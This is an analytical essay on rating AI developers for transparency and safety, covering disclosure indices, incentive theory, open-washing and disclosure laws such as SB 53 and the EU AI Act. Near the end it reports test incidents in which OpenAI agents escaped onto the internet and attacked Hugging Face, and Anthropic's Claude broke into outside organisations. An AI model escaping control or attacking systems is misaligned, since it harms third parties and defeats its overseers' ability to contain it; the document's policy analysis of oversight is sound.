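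The Future of Life Institute has also had some success in surveying companies directly. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had taken part in the institute's survey for the first time. The number was still five in July 2026, although the institute was by then grading a ninth company.

### Evidence from ratings of other companies

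Ranking Digital Rights is the closest precedent for the AI indices, and Stanford CRFM cites it as a model. It uses company disclosures to score large technology and telecommunications companies on their policies for users' privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen studied the 2018 edition, which covered 26 companies. According to Bommasani and colleagues, Kogen read the organisation's internal documents and interviewed people from 11 companies and 14 civil society groups, among others. Kogen concluded that the ranking had clearly influenced companies and that such indices can be useful to social movements.

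Interviews are useful for learning how a ranking enters a company's discussions, which outsiders otherwise rarely see. They are weaker evidence of how much the ranking changed what companies disclosed, because the companies that grant interviews may be the ones that took it most seriously, and nobody can observe what those companies would have disclosed without it.

The best evidence comparing rated companies with unrated ones comes from environmental ratings. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) studied several hundred American companies rated by an independent agency that advised investors on social responsibility. Partway through, the agency expanded the range of companies it covered. The newly covered companies had not chosen to be rated, which helped the researchers separate the effect of a rating from the effect of being the kind of company that seeks one.

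Chatterji and Toffel expected poor ratings to have the strongest effect, especially on companies that could improve cheaply or had more to gain by improving. The results supported these predictions. Companies with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than those with better ratings or none. For AI, this suggests that a low grade will be most effective at prompting the easiest disclosures, such as publishing a policy that already exists.

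Sharkey and Bromley (2015) studied the same kind of ratings by comparing the pounds of toxic chemicals released by companies that the agency KLD Research & Analytics added to its ratings between 2001 and 2004 with those released by companies that remained unrated. Chicago Booth's *One Way to Tame Polluters* explains that being rated affected emissions whatever rating a company received. Rated companies also cut emissions more when the agency rated more of their peers. This is encouraging for AI raters, who can cover most leading developers in a single table.

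Both studies measured what companies did rather than what they published, so they are indirect evidence about disclosure. The results are more impressive in one respect, because cutting pollution is harder than describing it. Factory emissions reports also gave researchers a measure separate from the rating, while the AI schemes have nothing comparable for most of what they grade.

Ratings from the same agency had a very different effect a decade earlier. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, in which companies that were rated favourably then cut back on socially responsible behaviour. BYU Marriott (2022), in an account of research on 379 companies from that decade, reports that charitable giving fell by 25 percent after companies received high marks for philanthropy.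 The same account suggests that a company may dislike a high rating if what it measures does not match what society values.

A grade therefore pushes a company to disclose more only if the people it wants to please see a high grade as good. Most of the public probably sees transparency as good, but an investor who thinks a developer's secrets are its main asset could read a score of 95 as a sign that the company is giving too much away.

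AI has one precedent in which companies named in an audit can be compared with companies it left out. In 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested face recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. A year later, Buolamwini and another researcher, Deborah Raji, tested five systems. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the three companies named in the first audit had reduced the differences considerably, while Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had differences about as large as those three had in 2017.

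That is strong evidence that naming a company can change its product, although the sample is tiny. Unlike anyone who grades disclosure, the auditors could run the systems and measure the errors themselves, so a company could not improve its result by writing a better description.

### When a letter motivates more than a number

A score out of 100 contains more information than a letter, but it may not give developers more reason to improve. In a 2010 paper on grading exams, Pradeep Dubey and John Geanakoplos assumed that students care mainly about their rank in the class. They showed that when students differ widely in ability, the best scheme with fixed boundaries always groups scores into broad grades.

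Letter grades can give AI developers a reason to make an effort when exact scores would not. Suppose two developers care only about finishing ahead of each other. The stronger one scores 80 if it makes an effort and 70 if it does not, and the weaker one scores 60 or 50. With exact scores, the stronger developer wins whatever either of them does, so neither has a reason to try. If the rater instead awards an A for 75 or more and a B for anything less, the stronger developer has to make the effort to win, because at 70 it would share a B with its rival.

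The weaker developer still has no reason to try, since it gets a B whether or not it does. Lowering the boundary to 55 reverses the incentives. The weaker developer can now match the stronger one's A by making an effort, while the stronger one gets an A even if it tries less. A letter scale therefore motivates developers near a boundary, and the rater has to decide which developers those should be.

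The Future of Life Institute's letter grades only partly have this effect, because the institute also publishes the numerical averages. xAI and DeepSeek both got an F in July 2026, but readers can see from the averages that xAI came closer to passing. If the institute had published only the letters, xAI would have had the stronger incentive to improve, because a slight improvement would have raised its grade to a D- but left DeepSeek with an F.

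Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen gave a different reason for broad grades in a 2018 paper. They found that when certification is voluntary, broad grades can leave the public better informed because more companies of middling quality apply.

The five developers illustrate this as well. If disclosure costs 25, the developer at 30 will never pay for an exact score, because it would keep only 5, less than the 10 that the worst developer is worth. Suppose the rater instead gives the developers at 50 and 30 the same grade, a C. Buyers value a C at 40, so each of the two keeps 15. Silence is now worth only 10, because only the worst developer is still silent, so both are better off applying. Buyers still can't tell 50 from 30, but they can now tell both from 10, which they couldn't do when all three were silent.

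This works only if buyers expect both developers to apply. While all three are silent, silence is worth 30, and neither of the two wants to give that up for 15. The argument also doesn't affect whether a company appears in the transparency index or the *AI Safety Index*, whose raters grade companies even when they refuse to cooperate. It fits the Model Openness Framework better, because developers choose whether to seek a class.

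A broad grade gives a developer no added incentive to disclose more if it cannot reach the next grade. White and colleagues require training data for their top class, along with other items such as the code that prepared the data and saved versions of the model from key stages of training. A developer whose lawyers have ruled out releasing the data gets no higher class for publishing the other items.

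## The case that grades produce box-ticking

Sceptics expect a developer that wants a better grade to earn the easy points and to take effort away from work that no rater measures. The economic reasoning goes back to Holmstrom and Milgrom, who asked in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) how an employer should pay someone with several tasks when it can measure only some of them.

### Why effort follows the measure

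Their opening example is a dispute over paying teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and good writing. In 1989, a South Carolina teacher gave her geography students answers to the state's tests to improve her own rating.

Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents can be right. Suppose a teacher spends t₁ hours on basic skills, which the school can measure, and t₂ hours on everything else, which it can't. The school pays a bonus of b for each hour's worth of basic skills. The effort costs the teacher C, which depends only on the total hours. The teacher then chooses the hours that make this as large as possible:

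b × t₁ − C(t₁ + t₂)

Moving an hour from the second task to basic skills adds b to the teacher's pay without adding to the total work, so even a tiny bonus draws all the effort to basic skills. Without a bonus, a teacher who likes the job enough to put in some hours anyway has no financial reason to neglect either task, so a fixed salary can be the better contract.

In the general version, the employer chooses a list of bonuses, α, to maximise B(t) − C(t) − ½rαᵀΣα, where B is the value of the work and C is its cost to the worker. The last term is the cost of making a cautious worker's pay depend on unreliable measurements, with r representing the worker's dislike of risk and Σ the unreliability. A large bonus for a badly measured task is expensive because it makes the worker's pay riskier, while a large bonus for a well-measured task draws effort away from the badly measured one. The case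 for rewarding a task therefore weakens as the tasks competing with it for effort become harder to measure.

A rater can easily check whether an AI developer's whistleblower policy is public, but not how thoroughly the developer looked for dangerous capabilities. If the same people prepare the policy and search for those capabilities, a grade that rewards publishing the policy takes time from the search.

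Defenders of grades can draw on the same paper, in which Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that the tasks don't compete for one person's attention. A large developer can have policy staff answer the rater while engineers test the models. A rater also isn't the developer's employer, and the developer still has other reasons to test models carefully, such as fear of lawsuits, pressure from customers and the staff's own convictions. Today's AI grades are probably too weak an incentive to override these reasons, but they may also be too weak to improve a developer's priorities.

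### Which points a developer buys

Even if disclosure takes nothing away from safety work, a developer still has to choose what to disclose. Suppose a grade has ten indicators worth one point each. Six, such as linking to the terms of use, take 1 unit of effort each. The other four, such as publishing a risk test that outsiders can repeat, take 10 units each. The developer gets a benefit worth 20 units only if it reaches the pass mark, and extra points add nothing to that.

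| Pass mark | Cheapest way to reach it | Cost | Gain minus cost | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Six cheap items | 6 | 14 | The six cheap items |
| 7 | Six cheap items and one costly one | 16 | 4 | Those seven items |
| 8 | Six cheap items and two costly ones | 26 | −6 | Nothing |
| 10 | All ten items | 46 | −26 | Nothing |

With a pass mark of 6, the developer passes without disclosing anything difficult. At 7, it makes one difficult disclosure, but at 8 it gives up. To find the best mark, the rater would have to know how difficult each disclosure is for the developer, which varies between developers.

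The last row works like the classes in White and colleagues' framework, which require every component. A developer can't reach such a class by box-ticking, because the easy items alone earn no credit. But only a developer that gains more than 46 from the label will try for it.

A points index has no pass mark, so a developer completes an indicator only when its points are worth more than its cost. If a point is worth 2 to the developer, it completes the six cheap indicators and stops. If the rater made each costly indicator worth six points, the developer would gain 12 from each for an outlay of 10, and it would complete all ten indicators. The transparency index gives every indicator the same weight, so it lacks this remedy.

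Developers have made choices much like those in the example. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), a peer-reviewed paper, reports that developers sometimes disclosed only the "least onerous" items on a subject. Of 14 developers, 12 described their model's risks and eight demonstrated them with examples, but only five had evaluated unintentional harm such as bias, and four had evaluated deliberate misuse.

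The pattern was similar a year later. Of the 13 companies Wan and colleagues scored in 2025, eight listed the safeguards they had trained into their models and five matched those safeguards to particular risks. Three published evidence of how well the safeguards worked, and none published enough for an outsider to repeat the evaluation.

These figures fit the sceptics' account, but they don't prove that grading shifted companies' effort, because companies would prefer the less burdensome disclosures even if nobody graded them. The figures also show that a company can raise its total score a long way before disclosing the information that outsiders most need.

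IBM's 95 points show how hard it is to recognise box-ticking. For 2025 the index team gave companies an example of a satisfactory answer to each question, and Wan and colleagues report that almost every IBM disclosure mirrors the format of those examples. IBM appears to have written to the test, but its answers also contain facts that nearly all of its rivals withhold. For example, IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final round of initial training.

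### The critique from open-model researchers

The most detailed criticism of an AI disclosure grade came out in October 2023, the same month as the first transparency index. Nathan Lambert, SE Gyges, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron argued on the blog of EleutherAI, the research group behind GPT-J, that the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product rather than how transparent it is.

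The critics' main example was BLOOM-Z, a multilingual language model from the BigScience collaboration. All four acknowledged that they had worked on it or belonged to institutions that had. The index listed BLOOM-Z under Hugging Face, the site that hosts it, and ranked it second of ten. The critics rescored it at 85 out of 100, well above Meta's first-place score of 54.

They attributed part of the difference to plain errors. The index gave BLOOM-Z no point for disclosing who owned the computers that trained it, although the paper linked at the start of its documentation included this information. It also marked the model down on data, although the model card linked to extensive documentation of the data.

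Hugging Face also lost points on questions that suit a company selling access to a model, such as what share of applications belonged to each market sector and how many people the model affected. People can download BLOOM-Z and run it elsewhere, so Hugging Face could answer only by monitoring them, which the critics considered a breach of trust. The critics counted more than ten questions that make no sense for a freely downloadable research model.

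The index also awarded points for policies on permitted users and behaviour. BLOOM-Z covers these in its licence, but the critics counted at least seven points that it lost because the scorers looked for terms of service instead.

OpenAI's GPT-4 received 48 points. It earned half the points for methods and basic facts, although OpenAI had published nothing of substance about how it built the model. The critics wrote that, from a researcher's standpoint, GPT-4 deserved a zero.

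In Stanford CRFM's subject-by-subject scores, BLOOM-Z beat GPT-4 by 60 percent to 20 on data and by 86 to 14 on labour. GPT-4 won by 57 percent to zero on risks and by 60 to zero on measures to reduce them. Whether BLOOM-Z was the more transparent model therefore depends largely on whether writing about a model's dangers counts as transparency.

Critics compare describing a model's possible harms to a gun company handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries, which may be good practice but doesn't make the company more transparent. This objection is strong against an indicator that a developer can satisfy with a general list of possible harms, but weaker against one that asks for the results of the developer's own tests. A gun maker that publishes how often its pistols misfire gives buyers information that only the company has.

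The critics' most serious charge is that the index makes transparency "a mostly pay-to-win game". A company can hire staff to write something about every item on the checklist, whether or not anyone learns from it. Large companies can afford this, but independent research groups and new competitors can't. The critics also expected some questions to encourage misleading answers. One was how to detect text written by a model. No reliable method was known, and they feared that developers would oversell methods that didn't work.

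The critique contained errors of its own. The original version of *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, which Lambert (2023) also published in his newsletter, rescored BLOOM-Z at 87 and overlooked a point that the index gave for releasing weights. It also complained that BLOOM-Z had lost points for not disclosing its contributors' pay and location, but by Stanford CRFM's figures the model had lost only one of the seven points for labour. The corrected version drops that complaint and acknowledges the point for weights.

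The index team replied that releasing weights helps a developer on six indicators, including those on access and change logs. Critics at EleutherAI then found that GPT-4 had earned five of the six even though OpenAI had not released its weights. By their count, three of the index's 100 points were for access to weights and training data, which they consider the two most basic matters.

### What the index team changed

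The 2024 edition kept all 100 questions but had developers write their own reports, so they no longer lost points when a searcher missed a paper. The top score, 85, went to the group behind StarCoder, which earned every available point on data, labour and computing. An open model from a research collaboration could evidently do very well on the questions critics had called biased when its developers answered them directly.

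Bommasani and colleagues insisted on explicit statements. A developer had to say who owned its hardware even if it thought the answer was obvious, because otherwise scorers might disagree. Several companies asked to have some questions marked "Not Applicable", but the yes-or-no scoring didn't allow it. The team also acknowledged that it had scored generously, usually rounding up when an answer seemed worth half a point.

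OpenAI's score rose by one point that year, and the only change in its disclosures was a statement about detecting machine-written text. OpenAI said that it had withdrawn its detector because it was inaccurate, which implied that it couldn't identify text from GPT-4. It had answered the question honestly, without the exaggeration about detection methods that critics had feared. A sceptic might still find it significant that OpenAI's only gain came from reporting something it couldn't do.

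The 2025 edition went further to meet the critics' objections. Wan and colleagues thank three outside experts, including Lambert, for reviewing the new indicators, and they concede that earlier editions awarded points for useless disclosures. A developer could once earn a point with a description as broad as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. A developer that claims outsiders can reproduce a test must now publish the code and prompts.

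The critics had also objected that developers who rent computers may not know how much energy those computers use. Such a developer can now earn the point by saying so and naming the company that has the figure. The critics thought a question about government inquiries was unfair to developers that had never received an inquiry, and that question has been removed.

The team added questions about how companies organise and oversee their work, but did not answer the central complaint by making the index suit research models. Open weights still earn one point directly. The team also continued to leave out nonprofit and academic developers because, it said, their practices naturally differ from those of businesses. This comes close to accepting the critics' description of the index as a measure of corporations. Leaving research groups out spares them an unsuitable test, but it also prevents readers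 from comparing their disclosures with those of companies.

The 2025 scores partly test the pay-to-win charge. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, as the critics would expect. Wan and colleagues also compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as released weights or a log of changes, where a better-written report makes little difference. The companies that wrote reports still averaged 4.6 points on these, compared with 3.5 for the others. The overall gap therefore reflects both a real difference in openness to outsiders and a difference in paperwork.

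Two start-ups also outscored much larger companies. Writer and AI21 Labs scored 72 and 66, while Google and Amazon wrote reports and scored 41 and 39. Google and Amazon can afford the staff, so a lack of money does not explain their lower scores. The 2025 edition graded only companies, so it is unknown whether a small research group could handle the work.

### Open-washing and the graded remedy

A developer can also get credit for openness without being rated, by releasing a model's weights, calling it open source and withholding the rest. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) describes how companies do this through "release by blogpost". The company announces the model on its own website, stresses its openness and adds a table of benchmark results. The table looks like one from a scientific paper, but no reviewer has checked it and the company chooses which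 rivals and tests to include.

Meta introduced Llama 2 and Llama 3 as open source. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi advertised Falcon as the "top-ranked open-source AI model", and Mistral claimed to have the best open source models. Journalists mostly repeated the claims. Headlines in Wired and Fortune, for example, called Llama 3 open source.

The European Open Source AI Index's news page, which carries Liesenfeld's *Open-washing and the EU AI act* (2024), traces open-washing to BERT, a language model that Google marketed as open source in 2018. In August 2025 the page called Lumo, an assistant from the privacy company Proton, "the least open 'open' AI assistant".

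Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that the loose use of "open" does practical harm. Researchers can't fully examine a model whose training data is secret, and small projects that publish everything struggle to attract funding when a large company gets the same credit for publishing less. The label can also have legal consequences. The February 2024 text of the EU's AI Act exempted models under a free and open licence from detailed technical documentation and required a public summary of the training content instead. Under such a rule, a company could escape scrutiny by releasing its weights under that kind of licence.

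They cite fair trade coffee as a precedent. The movement began by getting farmers better terms. Within a decade, multinationals such as Starbucks and Nestlé had adopted the label and used it for marketing, and sociologists found that the companies had captured it mainly by weakening its standards. A simple yes-or-no definition of open source AI would give lobbyists one target. A post in the Open Source Initiative forum discussion *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* draws on the same research and calls a licence and its definition a "single pressure point".

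Their remedy is to grade each part of a system separately as open, partly open or closed. A company that has released only its weights then gets credit for them, but its data and code are still marked closed. A lobbyist who wanted to weaken the whole scale would have to win the argument on 14 dimensions instead of one.

This makes open-washing an awkward case for sceptics, because a grade is the proposed remedy for a misleading claim. They can reply that any total score can mislead too. The developer in the earlier example could advertise a score of six out of ten, and few customers would look up the four points it missed. Showing a separate verdict for each criterion reduces this problem, provided that readers see all the verdicts.

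### Disclosure in place of safety

The sceptics' last argument applies even when disclosures are accurate and detailed. Publishing information is easier than changing conduct, and a company that has published a lot can cite those disclosures when someone asks for more. Bommasani and colleagues call this "transparency-washing" and acknowledge that technology companies have been accused of it before. The companies that gave less to charity after receiving high marks for philanthropy may be a parallel.

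In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue more broadly that disclosure fails to protect people, partly because it overloads them. A single document can contain more than anyone will read, and each new document leaves people with less attention for the others. Lawmakers like disclosure anyway, because it costs the government little and offends few people, so it can take the place of rules that would work. The 2025 transparency index alone contains 1,300 verdicts, each based on what a company said or did not say.

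Defenders answer that a grade is meant to relieve overload. A customer can read one number, and a journalist or regulator with a particular concern can look up the few relevant verdicts. This is a good answer to the complaint about volume but a weaker one to the complaint about displacement, since a legislator who reads only the total may decide that the industry is regulating itself. Bommasani and colleagues try to prevent this by listing the subjects on which developers stay silent and urging policymakers to consider intervening there.

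Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study media and technology, raised a different difficulty in a 2018 article, *Seeing without knowing*. People may see inside a system without understanding it, or understand it without having the power to change it. A published list of risk thresholds, for example, is of little use to someone who can't tell whether the thresholds are too high, or can't do anything if the company ignores them. An organisation can also hide important information by publishing it among a lot of unimportant material.

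The index team cites Ananny and Crawford and largely agrees with them. The team says transparency is no panacea but expects it to help when independent auditors, experts and affected communities use the information. Critics at EleutherAI also call transparency crucial to independent oversight, despite their low opinion of the score. On this view, outsiders can't hold a company to its risk thresholds until it has published them. This justifies asking for disclosure, but not treating a high total score as evidence that anyone is exercising oversight.

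Openness grades face a further objection, because releasing a model's weights can be dangerous. Once people have copies, the developer can't recall them, and a user with some skill can train the safeguards away. Artificial Analysis rewards the release of weights regardless of what the model can do. Under White and colleagues' framework, a developer that withheld a dangerous model's weights but published everything else would not qualify for any class.

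Defenders reply that an openness grade measures openness, and that Artificial Analysis does not present a perfect score as the ideal. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse acknowledge a trade-off between full openness and limiting risk, and their scale also gives credit for documentation, which a developer can publish while keeping the weights private. Open weights also have a safety benefit. EleutherAI's critics point out that without the weights and training data, outsiders have to take many of a developer's claims on trust.

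That benefit is considerable for a model with modest abilities. If a model could help someone build a weapon, its developer could give access only to selected testers. The developer can't earn credit for that choice under the openness grades, but could under the Future of Life Institute's indicator on protecting safeguards from removal.

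## The case that disclosure must be required by law and checked

A voluntary grade works best on developers that already want to be seen as open. xAI scored 14 out of 100 in the transparency index, left the index team to gather the evidence, and did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. It could not ignore a statute in the same way, and when California required developers to publish summaries of their training data, xAI sued the state.

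Advocates of legal duties conclude that only a law can make unwilling developers disclose, and that someone must check what they publish. Some people who grade AI developers share the concern about checking. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, argue that most of the new laws on training data will disappoint their supporters. Two of the ten writers, Rishi Bommasani and Kevin Klyman, also work on the transparency index.

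They describe three gaps. The specification gap is between what a law is meant to achieve and what it makes companies publish. The enforcement gap is between the legal duty to disclose and any means of making companies comply and tell the truth. The impact gap is between published information and changes in what companies do. They write about training data, which developers are especially secretive about, so the argument applies less strongly to documents such as whistleblower policies, which anyone can read and assess.

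### What a disclosure would have to contain

Shen and colleagues sort disclosures about data by what the developer provides. At level 1, it provides only descriptions, either of the dataset itself, such as its size and sources (1a), or of how it obtained the data, including licences, consent and the pay of data workers (1b). At level 2, it gives access to the data. Membership access (2a) lets a person submit a document and learn whether the training data included it. Subset access (2b) provides samples, and full access (2c) provides the whole dataset.

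They then match these levels to the purposes that people give for transparency:

| What someone wants to know | Least disclosure that would answer it | Difficulty of checking the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the data includes personal information | Descriptions of the dataset and its collection (1a, 1b) | Regulators may need the data itself, or must rely on complaints |
| Whether it includes a particular person's name or likeness | Membership access (2a) | The person can test whether the model reveals the information, but a failed test proves nothing |
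| Whether it includes a particular copyrighted work | Membership access (2a) | Somebody needs access to the actual data |
| Whether it represents society or a group of customers | A large random sample or the whole dataset (2b, 2c) | It is very hard to show that the developer left nothing out |
| Whether data workers received fair pay | A description of the supply chain (1b) | Consumers have no means of checking |

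Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires membership access, which would let people check whether a particular work is in the training data. California's law, for example, requires developers to disclose whether their data includes copyrighted material, but that does little to help an artist find out whether a specific drawing was used. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), an illustrator curious about Grok might learn where a dataset came from and when the developer collected it. The law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

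Disclosing data is poorly suited to some purposes. Supporters of the California law hoped it would help reduce bias, but Shen and colleagues reply that representative data is not sufficient for an unbiased model. They add that it is not necessary either, because a developer can correct for skewed data by giving some examples more weight during training.

Even whether a single document was in a model's training data can be hard to establish. An inspector who searches the data for an exact passage will miss paraphrases, misspellings and translations. The model's output is not conclusive either, because a model can sometimes reproduce a passage that was never in its training data by joining fragments from elsewhere. One possible remedy is a "canary", a unique phrase planted in a text to test later whether a model has learned it. Another is for the developer to register its dataset in encrypted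 form before training, then prove mathematically that it used nothing else. Neither method is ready for routine use on the largest models.

### Nutrition labels and the missing inspectors

Shen and colleagues treat the American nutrition panel as a warning, though campaigners for AI transparency often cite it as a model. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed standard nutrition labels in 1973, but it shares responsibility for food labels with the Department of Agriculture, which has different procedures and definitions. A third agency polices advertising.

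In 1994 the FDA tested a random sample of products and found that 48 percent misstated their vitamin A and C content. Both food agencies stopped using random sampling to verify labels. From 1998 to 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels.

Private lawsuits have done little to make labels more reliable in general. Under federal law, competitors can sue over a false label but consumers cannot. In 2014, the Supreme Court allowed the juice maker POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate juice. At the time, the government was challenging POM's own claims about preventing disease. Consumer groups can sue under state laws, but these cases are expensive.

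The 48 percent figure is alarming, but it does not measure how often companies misstated fat, sugar or salt. Fung and colleagues still judged nutrition labels moderately effective. Even with a wrong vitamin figure, a panel can help a shopper choose the less sugary of two cereals.

AI regulators face a harder job than food regulators. A laboratory can measure what is in a can of soup, but nobody can reliably work out what was in a training set from the finished model. The food agencies also employ many scientists and still found checking too costly. Shen and colleagues point out that government agencies have few AI experts, if any.

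### What AI developers must now publish

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025, so readers can compare companies. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by evaluating models, restricting their sale and fining developers.

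California has two laws, both in force since 1 January 2026. AB 2013 covers training data, and SB 53 covers frontier models, the most advanced ones. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table lists the main disclosure duties in both places.

| Law | What the developer must disclose | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Summary of training data, on the official template | Public | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
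| SB 53 | Safety framework (large developers) | Public | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53 | Report on each new or substantially modified model, with its abilities, limits and intended uses and the results of risk assessments | Public | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53 | Assessment of the risks from using its models, every three months or on a schedule the developer specifies (large developers) | California Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
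| SB 53 | Serious safety incidents, within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | California Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
| AB 2013 | High-level summary of training data | Public | $2,500 per violation, under the state's unfair competition law |

According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records laws, and the state will publish only anonymised annual summaries of them. Regulators may therefore have a good deal of information that raters cannot use.

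New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 resemble SB 53. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI places comparable obligations on companies that sign it. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* notes that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code all rely on safety frameworks that companies write themselves.

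SB 53 is weaker than its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have required annual audits by outsiders, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Under SB 53 the state can penalise a company for breaking its own published commitments, but the company decides what to commit to. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) identifies a basic weakness in the law, which is that companies have to describe their precautions but do not have to prove that they work.

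Specialists disagree about how much checking SB 53 provides. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a law that trusts companies to design their precautions but gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the Carnegie study also says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation, which implies that the state does not yet have the people to use its power to verify.

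### Compliance by late 2026

Most large developers complied with AB 2013 at once, though some published very little. Shen and colleagues examined the first summaries. OpenAI's short document lists publicly available data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google published one brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from Search to YouTube, which says that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law. None of the three summaries was specific enough to protect anyone's copyright or personal data.

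After a law required food labels to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies risked little by over-reporting it and a lot by leaving it out. For someone with an allergy, a warning on every product is almost as useless as no warning. Google's statement has the same defect, because it covers every Google service and says only that copyrighted work may be present.

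xAI's lawsuit is still undecided. The company argues that AB 2013 forces it to speak and takes its trade secrets, in breach of the US Constitution. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law. Brittain (2026), in *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports that xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, but MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes the judge as seeing "a distinct possibility" that it would. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later.

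There is better evidence that SB 53 has improved companies' paperwork than that it has improved their conduct. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or expanded safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The institute had previously given one of these companies a failing grade. The timing suggests that the law led developers to disclose more when a poor grade had not, although they may also have been responding to more capable models.

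Publishing a safety framework does not ensure that a developer follows it. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, saying the company had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including one on the danger of losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Whether or not the accusation is right, the group could make it only because the law had required OpenAI to make its commitments public, which allowed outsiders to try to hold the company to them.

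The largest test so far began by accident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. California sued OpenAI in November under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising close monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also states that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

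A rater scoring OpenAI's published safeguards could not have discovered that number. State investigators got it because they could demand answers. Even so, according to the complaint, OpenAI responded to subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages, so even legal demands did not quickly produce a full account. No court has yet tested these allegations.

SB 53's reporting duty might not have covered many of those 80 cases. Skadden's summary lists a loss of control as reportable when it causes death or bodily injury. An escape that hurts nobody would have to qualify some other way, for instance because the model deceived its developer in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe.

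Europe's regulators have so far only asked for information. The Commission's AI Office sent questions to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an account of Euronews reporting, says the office did so after judging the companies' voluntary documents insufficient. That judgement supports making disclosure a legal duty, but the outcome of the office's inquiry is uncertain. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January. The AI Act exempts research, and lawyers dispute whether it applies to incidents during testing.

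### Auditors and evaluators inside the companies

A regulator with few experts could rely on outsiders who work inside a company and see what raters cannot, such as whether the company ran the tests it describes. Several such arrangements began in late 2026, all by agreement with the companies.

On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The agreement puts into practice the White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments. The companies will choose their own auditors, and will do so before the minimum standards for their internal controls are settled, because those are not due until 31 January 2027.

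Anthropic went further in October, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Those evaluators work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

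These evaluators could close much of the enforcement gap at OpenAI and Anthropic because they could compare published claims with internal records, which none of the grades described so far involves. But unlike bank examiners, whom banks must admit by law, they work by invitation, and a developer can decline to renew it. Evaluators who know this have some reason to be tactful. Outsiders also know less about some other developers than about these two, so embedded evaluation has so far had the same limited reach as voluntary grades.

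### When a legal benefit depends on openness

A legislature can also attach a benefit to a grade. The EU's AI Act does something close to this by excusing open-source models from some documentation duties. The exemption doesn't cover open models that the developer sells or models that the Act classes as a systemic risk. Someone then has to decide how open a model must be to qualify, and developers have a financial stake in that decision.

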